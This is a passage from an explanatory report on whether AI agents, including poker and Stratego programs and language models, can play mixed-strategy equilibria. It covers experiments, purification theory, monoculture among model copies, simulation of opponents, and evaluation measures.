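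Such a program can easily draw an action at random, but has difficulty finding the right distribution to draw from. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) reports that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10⁷¹ states, and that the best algorithms for approximating an equilibrium could handle about 10¹² at the time. Developers therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, which might treat similar hands as identical. The program then used the smaller game's equilibrium strategy in the real game.

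The abstraction's exact probabilities may be wrong for the real game, so Ganzfried and colleagues tested two ways of changing them. Purification always plays the most likely action. Thresholding sets every probability below a cut-off to zero and scales up the rest.

A small zero-sum game shows how purification can help. Each cell gives player 1's payoff.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
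| Up | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the abstraction leaves out Right, player 1 plays Up with probability 1/3 in the smaller game's equilibrium. In the full game's equilibrium, player 2 always plays Right and player 1 always plays Down. Against Right, the smaller game's mix earns −2 on average, while always playing its most likely action, Down, earns −1. Ganzfried and colleagues prove that purification can do arbitrarily better than the original mix in games like this one, and arbitrarily worse in others.

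To see which happens more often, they generated 1.5 million random zero-sum games with four actions per player. In each game, they left out one action per player, solved the smaller game, and played player 1's resulting strategy against player 2's equilibrium strategy in the full game. Purification raised player 1's payoff in 17.4% of the games, lowered it in 11.5% and made no difference in the rest. A program that used purification also won one of the two-player no-limit divisions of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

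They attribute this to overfitting. A small probability may come from a flaw in the abstraction or an algorithm that hasn't finished converging, and the real game may not require it. Rare actions also mainly protect a player against exploitation, and few programs tried to exploit their opponents. Of 17 competition entries that came with a description, 15 played a fixed strategy throughout.

In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), Ganzfried reports that some thresholding made a limit hold'em program less exploitable even in the worst case, although one might expect a purified program to be easier to exploit. He adds that theory offers little explanation for this result. A purified poker program is still somewhat unpredictable, because its moves depend on cards that the opponent can't see.

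By 2015, programs had begun to recompute their mixes during play. For the part of the game that the players had reached, Ganzfried and Sandholm computed a more accurate solution than the stored table held. They proved that in some games this can produce a highly exploitable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the opponent has already chosen in secret, and the program assumes that the opponent picked each move with equal probability. Rock, paper and scissors then all earn 0 on average, so "always play rock" counts as an optimal solution, but an opponent who learns of this will play paper every time.

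### Stratego and after

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, used a neural network instead of the poker programs' table to give a probability for every legal move. It reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

The network uses a softmax, which never gives a legal move a probability of exactly zero. This is a problem in long games, because a player with a 1% chance of a serious blunder on each move has an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 moves. DeepMind's published code for the method therefore sets probabilities below 3% to zero and rounds the others to multiples of 1/32.

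DeepNash's distribution for any one move thus has a C of at most 32, so five coin flips are enough to draw from it. In Orzech and Rinard's eight-action game, where player 1 needs C = 34, the same code would never play action 4, because that action's probability, 1/34, is just below the cut-off. Leaving it out does little harm, and the best strategy within capability 33 also omits it. In the hide-or-run game, the cut-off could be ruinous, because a player that ran with probability 2% per round would never run. Whether to keep small probabilities in a long game therefore depends on whether the rare action is a mistake or a necessary part of the strategy.

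Stratego also requires a mix over starting positions. There are 10³³ of these, according to notes on a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Samuel Sokota, far too many to store in a table. Sokota's system places the pieces one cell at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the pieces already placed, so it only needs enough memory for its network. Even an equal mix over all 10³³ positions would take only about 110 random bits, so limited randomness isn't an obstacle either.

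Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that their Stratego system plays far better than the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learns by playing against itself and also searches during the game, so its final mix depends on that search as well as the stored network.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a newer system that plays a real-time strategy game with partial information and uses no search. Its network learned from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's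 parameters over training consistently played better than the latest version.

Such results show that an agent with a good stored policy and an ordinary random number generator can play very well in games where opponents can exploit predictable play. They don't show how close the agent is to equilibrium, because a strategy can beat every human who plays against it and still have a weakness that nobody has found.

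### Language models follow their own prize

Foster tested whether language models can find the equilibrium mix themselves, using the game in which only Row's prize for Top and Left changes. With a base prize of $100, the payoffs to Row and Column are as follows.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $100 × k, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

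Each of the six models played both roles, with k = 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant", listed both players' earnings and labelled the actions with neutral letters. It didn't mention equilibrium or instruct the model to randomise or to earn as much as possible. Nobody received any money.

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time at every k, because Column's payoffs never change, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

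The models instead favoured the option with the larger prize. At k = 8, when they reasoned first and had no randomiser, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies. At k = 4, five of the six models already chose Top in more than 97% of replies, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64%. Changing the base prize tenfold changed no model's average share of Top choices by more than 4.4 percentage points.

At k = 2, where the two actions are equally attractive, the models playing as Row picked whichever action the prompt listed first in 97 to 100% of replies. Foster had varied the listing order, so every model's overall share of Top was close to one half. The models weren't mixing, though, because an opponent who knew the order could have predicted nearly every move.

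### People do the same

In Goeree and Holt's experiment with human subjects, the prize for Top and Left was 320 cents and the other payoffs were 40 or 80 cents, the same ratios as in the game with k = 8. With that prize, 96% of Row players chose Top. When Goeree and Holt lowered the prize to 44 cents, only 8% chose Top, although the equilibrium probability was still one half. Column players came closer to equilibrium. With the large prize, 16% chose Left, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium.

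Each person made a single choice in each game, so these figures are shares of a group and don't show that anyone randomised. Choosing Top also doesn't seem to have been a mistake. Against Column players who choose Left 16% of the time, Top earns Row an average of 2.12 times the base prize and Bottom earns 1.84 times, so a Row player who correctly guessed how people behave would have chosen Top every time.

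The same reasoning partly justifies the language models' play. At k = 8, Top is the better reply to any Column player that chooses Left more than 12.5% of the time. As Column, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 all chose Left more often than that, while Gemini and Qwen3.8 chose it less than 2% of the time, which made Bottom the better reply to them. Always playing Top is a reasonable bet against an unknown participant in a single game. It becomes a weakness if the opponent knows which model it faces, because every copy of that model is likely to play Top.

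### Solving the game and then picking one action

Foster also read 68 randomly chosen replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. In 45 of the 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model correctly worked out the equilibrium mix. In all 48, it then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

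The reasons differed by role. As Column, the models often chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability. Purification also plays the likelier action every time, but here doing so replaces a correct mix. Other replies correctly noted that Left and Right give Column the same payoff in equilibrium, then chose Left because it can give the two players more in total. This is the same problem as in the rock-paper-scissors example, because an opponent who can predict the choice has no reason to keep playing its own equilibrium mix.

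In most of the replies as Row, the agents either judged that the chance of Left was higher than 1/k or treated Left and Right as equally likely. If Left and Right are equally likely and k = 8, Row earns on average 4.5 times the base prize from Top and 1.5 times from Bottom.

Gemini's replies contradicted each other across the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top the better choice. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, so it always chose Right. If Gemini, playing Row, had predicted that Column would reason this way, it would have chosen Bottom. Behavioural economists describe such play with level-k models, in which a player thinks only a fixed number of steps ahead of its opponent.

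Some of Gemini's replies also identified the experiment. At the $100 base prize, 13% of its replies overall, and 42% of its replies as Row with k = 4, named Goeree or Holt. Its behaviour in this game may therefore partly reflect training data about the human results, and could differ in an unfamiliar game.

The three open models also played without reasoning, which brought them closer to equilibrium as Row but moved them further from it as Column. At k = 8, Nemotron chose Top 55% of the time and Qwen 65%, but Gemma chose it 97% of the time. As Column, all three chose Left more often than they did with reasoning, when Gemma and Nemotron already chose it too often and Qwen too rarely. Their choices also depended on the order and labels of the actions in the prompt. Gemma picked the first-listed action 78% of the time, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was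 labelled Z than when it was labelled W. Raising the temperature pushed choices towards one half, whatever the equilibrium was. For Gemma as Column with k = 8, this raised the share of Left from 28% to 32%, further from the required 12.5%.

### A randomiser helps only if the model uses it well

Foster then offered the models the same optional randomiser as in the task with stated probabilities. At k = 2, all six used it in at least 96% of decisions. The table shows the results at k = 8, in percentages.

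| Model | Top as Row, no tool | Top as Row, with tool | Left as Column, no tool | Left as Column, with tool | Decisions using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 99 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 56 |
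| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 93 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | |

Haiku came closest to the equilibrium mix. Its choices didn't differ significantly from equilibrium in either role at k = 4 or k = 8. Luna was also fairly close but chose Top too often.

Gemma's results show most clearly that access to the tool isn't enough to make an agent play the equilibrium mix. Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where its reasoning favored neither action, but in only 7% at the two larger prizes, where it continued to choose Top nearly every time.

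Nemotron, by contrast, randomised with the wrong probabilities when it played Column. At k = 8, it used the tool in most decisions and played Top about half the time, as it should, but as Column it chose Left more than twice as often as equilibrium requires.

Gemini sometimes drew a number but didn't act on it. As Column, it used the tool in 422 of its 720 decisions at k = 4 and k = 8. If it had used each number to play the equilibrium mix, it would have chosen Left about 89 times in those 422 decisions, but it chose Left only 14 times in all 720.

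### How much an opponent could gain

Suppose a model always plays Top as Row in the game with k = 8 and a base prize of $100. A Column player who knows this can play Right every time and earn $200, a third more than the equilibrium average of $150. The model then earns $100 instead of its own equilibrium average of $187.50.

Foster estimated such gains from the actual choices by splitting the replies to each prompt in half, finding the opponent's best action against one half, and measuring that action's payoff against the other. The table gives the opponent's extra earnings as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

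| Model | Gain without tool | Gain with tool | 95% interval with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | −7.3 to 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | −1.9 to 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 to 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 8.9 to 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 to 17.3 |

With the tool, an opponent could still gain about 4 to 14% against four of the models. Without the tool, Nemotron was the easiest to exploit because, as Column, it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies. When Left was listed first, a Row player who knew this could choose Top and almost always collect the large prize.

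Foster detected no gain against Haiku or Luna, but each model gave only ten replies per prompt. The data don't rule out gains of up to 14% against Haiku and 18% against Luna for an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities instead of having to estimate them from so few replies.

### When the random choice comes for free

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) went further and supplied the random move itself. Its game is based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the player with the faster horse wins a point. If the speeds are equal, the players split the point.

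Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent chooses at random, all 5,040 ways to pair the two players' horses are equally likely, whatever order the player uses and however it reacts to earlier rounds, so no plan can do better than any other. Yang confirmed this numerically.

Before each round, the software privately suggested to each model a random horse from those the model had left. A model could play the equilibrium just by accepting every suggestion, without generating random numbers or doing any arithmetic.

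Yang tested five models from early 2025 in matches of ten tournaments, using three prompts. One included the story and encouraged clever strategies, another gave only the rules, and the third gave the equilibrium, which is uniform random choice. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the randomly suggested horse with every prompt. Doubao kept playing its fastest horses early, even after ten tournaments. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) accepted the suggestion much more often when the prompt gave the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong.

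The story sometimes led even the stronger models back to fixed plans. At one point o4-mini suggested that random choice was the equilibrium, but in later rounds it suggested that the best strategy might be more complicated. In a small trial with people, one player also began with clever plans and kept losing, then used prime numbers to choose horses unpredictably and broke even.

Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising. Yang interprets this as an attempt to exploit predictable play. That would be sensible, because the random strategy only breaks even on average, however badly the opponent plays, so a player who can predict the opponent's horses should abandon it.

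The measure tracks only whether a model accepts the suggested horse. When seven horses remain, accepting it multiplies by 4.6 the odds that the model is deliberately randomising, and refusing it multiplies them by 0.4. A model that refused every suggestion but chose unpredictably by some other method would therefore be wrongly classified as having a fixed plan.

### Reacting to the last round

In repeated games, a model's reactions to earlier results can also make it predictable. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock scores 4 points instead of 3. As in matching pennies, the extra point changes what the opponent should do. In equilibrium, each player plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

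Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, played 50-round matches against each other. In 63 of 126 runs, a model's next move depended significantly on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 human players.

The models then faced two programs that followed simple rules. One repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The models outscored it by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 6.3 for people. The other repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People outscored this program by 24.7 points, but the models lost to it by 15.6, and DeepSeek-R1 lost by 52.7. The equilibrium mix would have tied with either program on average, so the models did worse against the second one than they would have by playing that mix.

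These are older models, and their losses have at least two possible causes. A model may misjudge what its opponent will do, or it may predict this correctly and still choose a bad move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

### From a belief to a move

Sobotka and colleagues had three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, play repeated 2×2 games against opponents that drew every move from the same fixed distribution. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Just before each answer, the researchers estimated the opponent's distribution using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. They then compared the model's choice with the best reply to that estimate.

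The best reply to the decoded estimate would have had a higher payoff than Llama's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Acting on the decoded estimate would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

Counting how often the best reply wins could exaggerate the problem, because a mixed choice can never have a higher expected payoff than the best reply to a correct estimate. But the gap remained when the researchers replaced each model's mix with its most likely action. A similar formula that used only the moves listed in the prompt estimated the opponent's distribution almost as well as the probe, so the probe may be doing the estimating itself. However, the models also failed to act on estimates that they stated in words, which involve no probe.

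Part of the gap came from a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but when B was the best reply, it gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs. The newer GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

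This experiment tested best replies to a fixed opponent, for which a single action is enough, so it shows that a model can choose the wrong strategy even when it needs no randomness. In a separate test with zero-sum games, the probes also recovered the equilibrium mix from the models' internal activity more accurately than the models' stated answers did. A formula of the same kind using only the payoffs in the prompt did little better than chance, so the networks seem to compute at least part of the answer before they choose.

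### Separating selection from implementation

Foster's two tasks roughly separate failures to choose the right mix from failures to carry it out. Averaged over the six models, an opponent's estimated gain fell from 28% without the randomiser to 6% with it. All six could follow a stated distribution almost exactly with the same tool, so the remaining 6% comes mainly from choosing the wrong mix. For example, Gemma did not randomise at large prizes, and Nemotron used the wrong probabilities. The weaker models' disregard for the free random horse in Yang's game was also a failure of choice, because that option left them nothing to implement.

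The 22 points that disappeared are harder to classify. Some of the improvement certainly came from implementation, because Haiku and Qwen had worked out the right mix without the tool but couldn't draw from it. But the offer of a random number may also have suggested to the models that they should randomise, and Foster notes that the comparison can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the paragraph describing the tool. The model's reply that it had to pick one action also suggests that a model without a way to randomise may give up on selecting a mix at all.

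Poker and Stratego programs have almost no trouble carrying out a mixed strategy, because ordinary software draws their moves. Their errors come from the stored or computed strategy, which purification deliberately changes. Software can also draw a language model's moves when someone already knows the right distribution. Foster recommends stating that distribution in the prompt and supplying the randomiser. If the model must choose the mix itself, its developer can check before deployment how often it plays each action, although this check only detects errors and doesn't correct them.

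## Can the prediction hold if no single agent randomises?

An agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances can still be unpredictable to an opponent who doesn't know those circumstances. Game theorists have used this idea to explain mixed equilibria without assuming that anyone randomises. Equilibrium predictions could also hold for AI agents that can't randomise, as long as something else varies their choices in the right proportions.

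### Small private differences in payoffs

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, supposed that each player's payoffs differ slightly from those in the table, in a way that only that player knows. In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player gets a small bonus for showing heads, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.1 pennies. Each knows its own bonus but not the other's. In equilibrium, both follow simple rules:

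- Row shows heads if its bonus exceeds 0.0487 pennies, and tails otherwise.
- Column shows heads if its bonus exceeds 0.0512 pennies, and tails otherwise.

Column's bonus exceeds its threshold 48.8% of the time. Without its own bonus, Row would therefore lose an average of 0.0244 pennies by showing heads and win 0.0244 by showing tails. Row prefers heads exactly when its bonus exceeds the difference, 0.0487. Row shows heads 51.3% of the time, and Column's threshold follows from that in the same way.

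Neither player randomises, and each almost always has a definite preference, but neither can predict the other's choice much better than a fair coin toss. If the largest possible bonus is 0.01 pennies, the frequencies are 50.1% and 49.9%. Harsanyi's purification theorem extends this result to every equilibrium of almost all finite games. Small independent payoff differences give pure equilibria whose frequencies approach the original mix as the differences shrink.

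The private bonuses make each agent's choices vary, and the threshold at which an agent switches actions determines how often it plays each one. In the earlier game with a prize of 8, suppose Row gets such a bonus for Top and Column for Left. Column must then choose Left only if its bonus exceeds 0.088, which happens 11.9% of the time. An agent with quirks will reach this threshold only if it also responds correctly to very small differences in expected payoff, but the language models that Foster tested usually just followed the large prize.

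Purification can also fail in games with several moves. In a 1998 example by the economist V. Bhaskar, each young person can give some income to an old person, hoping to receive a gift in old age. Each sees only whether the previous young person gave. In one mixed equilibrium, young people give if they saw a gift and randomise if they didn't, so everyone gives. If small private differences in generosity replaced the randomising, each young person would make the same choice whatever they saw, because what they saw doesn't affect their own payoffs. Giving would then bring no reward in old age, so people would stop giving.

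### Private information in place of coin flips

A player can also base its choice on private information that has nothing to do with payoffs. Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1982 that such signals can replace randomising under two conditions:

- No single value of a player's signal has positive probability, so the player can divide the values in any proportions.
- Each player's signal is independent of everything the other players observe.

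They also showed why independence matters. Suppose Row sees a number x and Column sees a number y, and all pairs between 0 and 1 with x no larger than y are equally likely. Row then knows that y lies between x and 1. In an equilibrium of matching pennies, Column must show heads for half of the values in that range, whatever x is. This requires Column to show heads for half of the values in every interval, however short. But a pure strategy assigns each value either heads or tails, so no pure strategy can meet this requirement.

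Column can still make its choice almost unpredictable to Row, who knows x, by showing heads whenever the sixth decimal digit of y is even. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) proves that, under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a pure strategy can replace any mixed strategy with little effect on anyone's expected payoff.

An AI agent's private context, such as a customer's records or an earlier conversation, could serve as its signal. The opponent must not know the context or see anything that reveals it, and the agent must turn the context into actions in the right proportions. A signal with m equally likely values can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/m. To play its equilibrium strategy exactly, player 1 in the eight-action game would therefore still need a signal that it can divide into 34 equally likely parts.

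In Foster's experiment, the order in which the prompt listed the actions was an accidental signal of this kind. With k = 2, the models playing Row nearly always took the first-listed action, so an opponent who didn't know the order would have found both actions equally likely. But Foster changed the order of both players' actions together, so a Column player with the corresponding prompt could have inferred Row's order and mismatched nearly every time.

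The signal also produced the wrong frequencies when the prize was larger. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 as Row chose Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompt versions. Averaging over more prompt versions would not bring the share of Top choices down to one half.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, object that people usually have reasons for their choices and don't let irrelevant factors decide them. This objection is weaker for language models, whose choices clearly depend on the order and labels of the actions. A stronger objection of theirs is that if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium. Similarly, a developer who rewrites a prompt template could unknowingly change how often thousands of agents choose each action. Osborne and Rubinstein also ask anyone who relies on this reading to specify the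 signals, which economists rarely do.

They go on to ask why the signals should be independent at all. When interests partly coincide, correlated signals can do better. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player earns 4.67 on average. Suppose a device picks state x, y or z with equal probability. Row learns only whether the state is x, and Column learns only whether it is z. Row plays Bottom in state x and Top otherwise, while Column plays Right in state z and Left otherwise. Neither gains by ignoring its signal, they never end up at (0, 0), and each earns 5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, and it needs a carefully designed signal. In matching pennies, it could not leave both players better off than independent coin flips, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

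### A mix as the opponent's belief

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995), each player chooses a definite action, and the mixed strategy describes what the opponent believes about that choice, not how often the player takes each action.

Suppose each of two players knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes about their play. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the players' beliefs about each other must then form a Nash equilibrium. If Column thinks that Row might play Top, then Top must be a best reply to Row's belief about Column, because Column knows that Row is rational. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible, so each belief assigns probability only to best replies to the other belief.

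With three or more players, two of them might disagree about what the third will do. The theorem then also requires the players' beliefs to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Any differences between the players' beliefs must come only from differences in their information.

Gemini's beliefs in Foster's game aren't consistent in this way, because its expectations of Column when it played Row contradicted its own reasoning when it played Column.

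Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the belief reading predicts very little. It predicts only that each player will choose some best reply to its belief, and at a mixed equilibrium every action in the support is a best reply. A model that always plays Top is therefore consistent with it. But the reading also requires the model's opponent to keep believing that Top and Bottom are equally likely, which makes no sense for anyone who has run the model a few dozen times. The reading suits a single meeting between strangers better than play against a widely available model.

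In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Ariel Rubinstein (1991) treats game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict, rather than an attempt to predict behaviour, so he would not count weak predictions as a failure. But a developer deciding whether to let an agent set prices or audits needs to predict how it will behave.

### A mix as a population

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis contains an interpretation of mixed-strategy equilibrium in which nobody has to randomise. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the thesis calls this the "mass action" interpretation. It does not appear in Nash's other publications.

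Each game could pair a Row player and a Column player drawn at random from two large populations. If half of the Row players always show heads and the other half always show tails, a Column player who can't tell which kind it has met faces a 50% chance of each.

The six models in Foster's experiment come close to such a population when they play Column. At k = 8, without a randomiser, they chose Left 17% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. The individual models ranged from 0% to 47%, so an opponent who could recognise them would do much better than one who couldn't. As Row, all six models nearly always chose Top, so averaging across them did not produce the equilibrium mix.

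Even if a population plays each move with the right frequency, those frequencies may not last. Osborne and Rubinstein give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie gives both players a small amount, say 0.1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3 and scores about 0.033 on average. A small group that always plays rock would score the same against the rest of the population but 0.1 against each other, so it would do slightly better overall and could spread. In a population of AI agents, the frequencies also depend on which models people choose to use, often for reasons unrelated to the game.

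### Copies of one model

If many people use the same model with the same prompt, every copy draws its action from the same distribution. The population can then mix only as well as one copy does, and if one copy always plays the same action, the whole population plays it. Foster notes that users of one model may inherit the same strategic biases, so an opponent can use what it learned against one agent to beat others.

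*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies choose alike. The study gave 301 people and 16 language models twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants could give any valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and others for differing. The models received no money, only a description of the reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

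| Pair | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The game that rewards different answers has many pure equilibria, since any pair of different answers is one. But two identical players who can't communicate can't decide who gives which answer. A player who chooses at random among n answers, with equal probability, guarantees a success rate of (n − 1)/n, or about 96% for letters of the alphabet, while two copies that always give the same answer never succeed.

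Most models changed their answers when the reward favoured differing, and their reasoning usually described a search for obscure answers. But copies that search in the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93%, about as often as when they had no reason to differ. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

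Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to separate the copies:

- Telling the models that they faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points.
- Raising the temperature to its highest setting lowered agreement, but people still differed more often.
- Giving each copy the age, occupation and other characteristics of a different person also left the models behind people. Varied private contexts therefore didn't supply enough variation by themselves.
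- Asking each copy to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random lowered agreement from 26% to 12% among the models still available for this test.

When one copy used the list and the other answered normally, they agreed 4% of the time. Giving copies different procedures can therefore work better than asking them all to randomise the same way.

Choosing alike can do harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In Ballestero and colleagues' example, two firms use AI agents to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies cover letters, 73% of each firm's new workers are highly productive. If both study the same type of document, they make the same mistakes and the share falls to 69%.

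### When the opponent can run the agent first

An opponent who has a copy of an agent may be able to simulate it before choosing a move. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to do this. They assume that the simulator learns the other player's exact move, including the result of any random draw.

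In matching pennies, a player who can simulate their opponent for less than a penny should always do so, because they then win every round, even if the opponent flips a fair coin. In any zero-sum game, giving one player the option to simulate the other can't leave the simulator worse off, or the other player better off, than at the original equilibrium.

Being predictable can help both sides when the problem is a lack of trust. In one example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she refuses. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, then in the better equilibrium the company supplies a defecting assistant 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without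 checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

Each assistant in this equilibrium always cooperates or always defects, so none of them randomises. Instead, the company chooses at random which program to supply, and Alice chooses at random whether to check it.

Simulation can also prevent cooperation. Suppose two partners could share the profits of a project, but one must protect the money with a four-letter password. A random password is safe from guessing. But if the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, the first won't join the project, and both miss out on the profits.

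### What private randomness changes

A simulator can't predict an agent's exact move if the agent chooses it using random numbers the simulator can't see. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals only the agent's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, learning that an agent plays each move with probability 1/3 gives an opponent no advantage.

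A language model has this protection only if it samples at a positive temperature with private random numbers. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who knows its probabilities can then gain exactly the strategy's exploitability. That gain is zero against a correct equilibrium mix and nearly a penny per round against a matching-pennies player that shows heads 98% of the time. A private context can also mislead an opponent who simulates the model, because they may run the right model on the wrong input.

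In Alice's case, private randomness leaves both her and the company worse off than if the assistant couldn't randomise at all. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any assistant that cooperates at least 80% of the time, because trusting it then earns her at least zero on average. The company therefore gains by lowering the cooperation rate to 80%. But at that rate Alice doesn't recover her $7,000, so she stops simulating and refuses again. Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 paper proves that this kind of simulation can't improve on the original equilibrium for both players in such simple trust games.

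The result changes if Alice can choose how much to trust. In the 2024 paper's version, full trust earns her $20,000 if the agent cooperates and costs her $100,000 if it defects, while partial trust earns $10,000 or costs $25,000. If the agent cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers partial to full trust, which also earns the other side less. The other side therefore has a reason to keep the rate at about 88%. At that rate, Alice earns about $5,900 on average before paying for the simulation, so both sides can gain if simulation is cheap enough.

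All of this assumes that the program Alice tests is the one she will deal with, and that it can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. According to the 2023 paper, the other party could supply fake source code or change the program afterwards, and more capable agents may be harder to fool.

The possibility of simulation also gives a player a direct reason to get its own probabilities right, which it lacks in an ordinary mixed equilibrium. Suppose Column in matching pennies thinks there is a 10% chance that Row has learned its mix. Showing heads 60% of the time would then cost Column an average of 0.02 pennies per round, while an equal mix would cost nothing. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* generalises this idea by having each player privately assign some probability to its strategy being found out. This probability has the same role as Harsanyi's private bonus. Almost every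 player then strictly prefers its choice to the alternatives, and in matching pennies that choice is to flip a fair coin.

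## How can an evaluation tell whether an agent is mixing?

To find out whether opponents could exploit an agent, a developer can run it many times and measure how often it chooses each action, whether its choices follow a pattern, whether it gives the same answer when it faces the same decision twice, and how much an opponent could earn against it. Each of these measures can miss a predictable player, as some simple ways of playing matching pennies show. A rerun gives the player the same prompt and past moves. The last two columns give the opponent's average gain per round in pennies.

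| Player | Share of heads | Switches between rounds | Same answer on a rerun | Gain from one fixed action | Gain from reacting to past moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin that lands heads 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 52% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alternates heads and tails | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats heads, heads, tails, tails | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
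| Picks the first-listed side, in a shuffled list | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last player seems safe from both kinds of opponent, but anyone who knows the order of the list wins every round.
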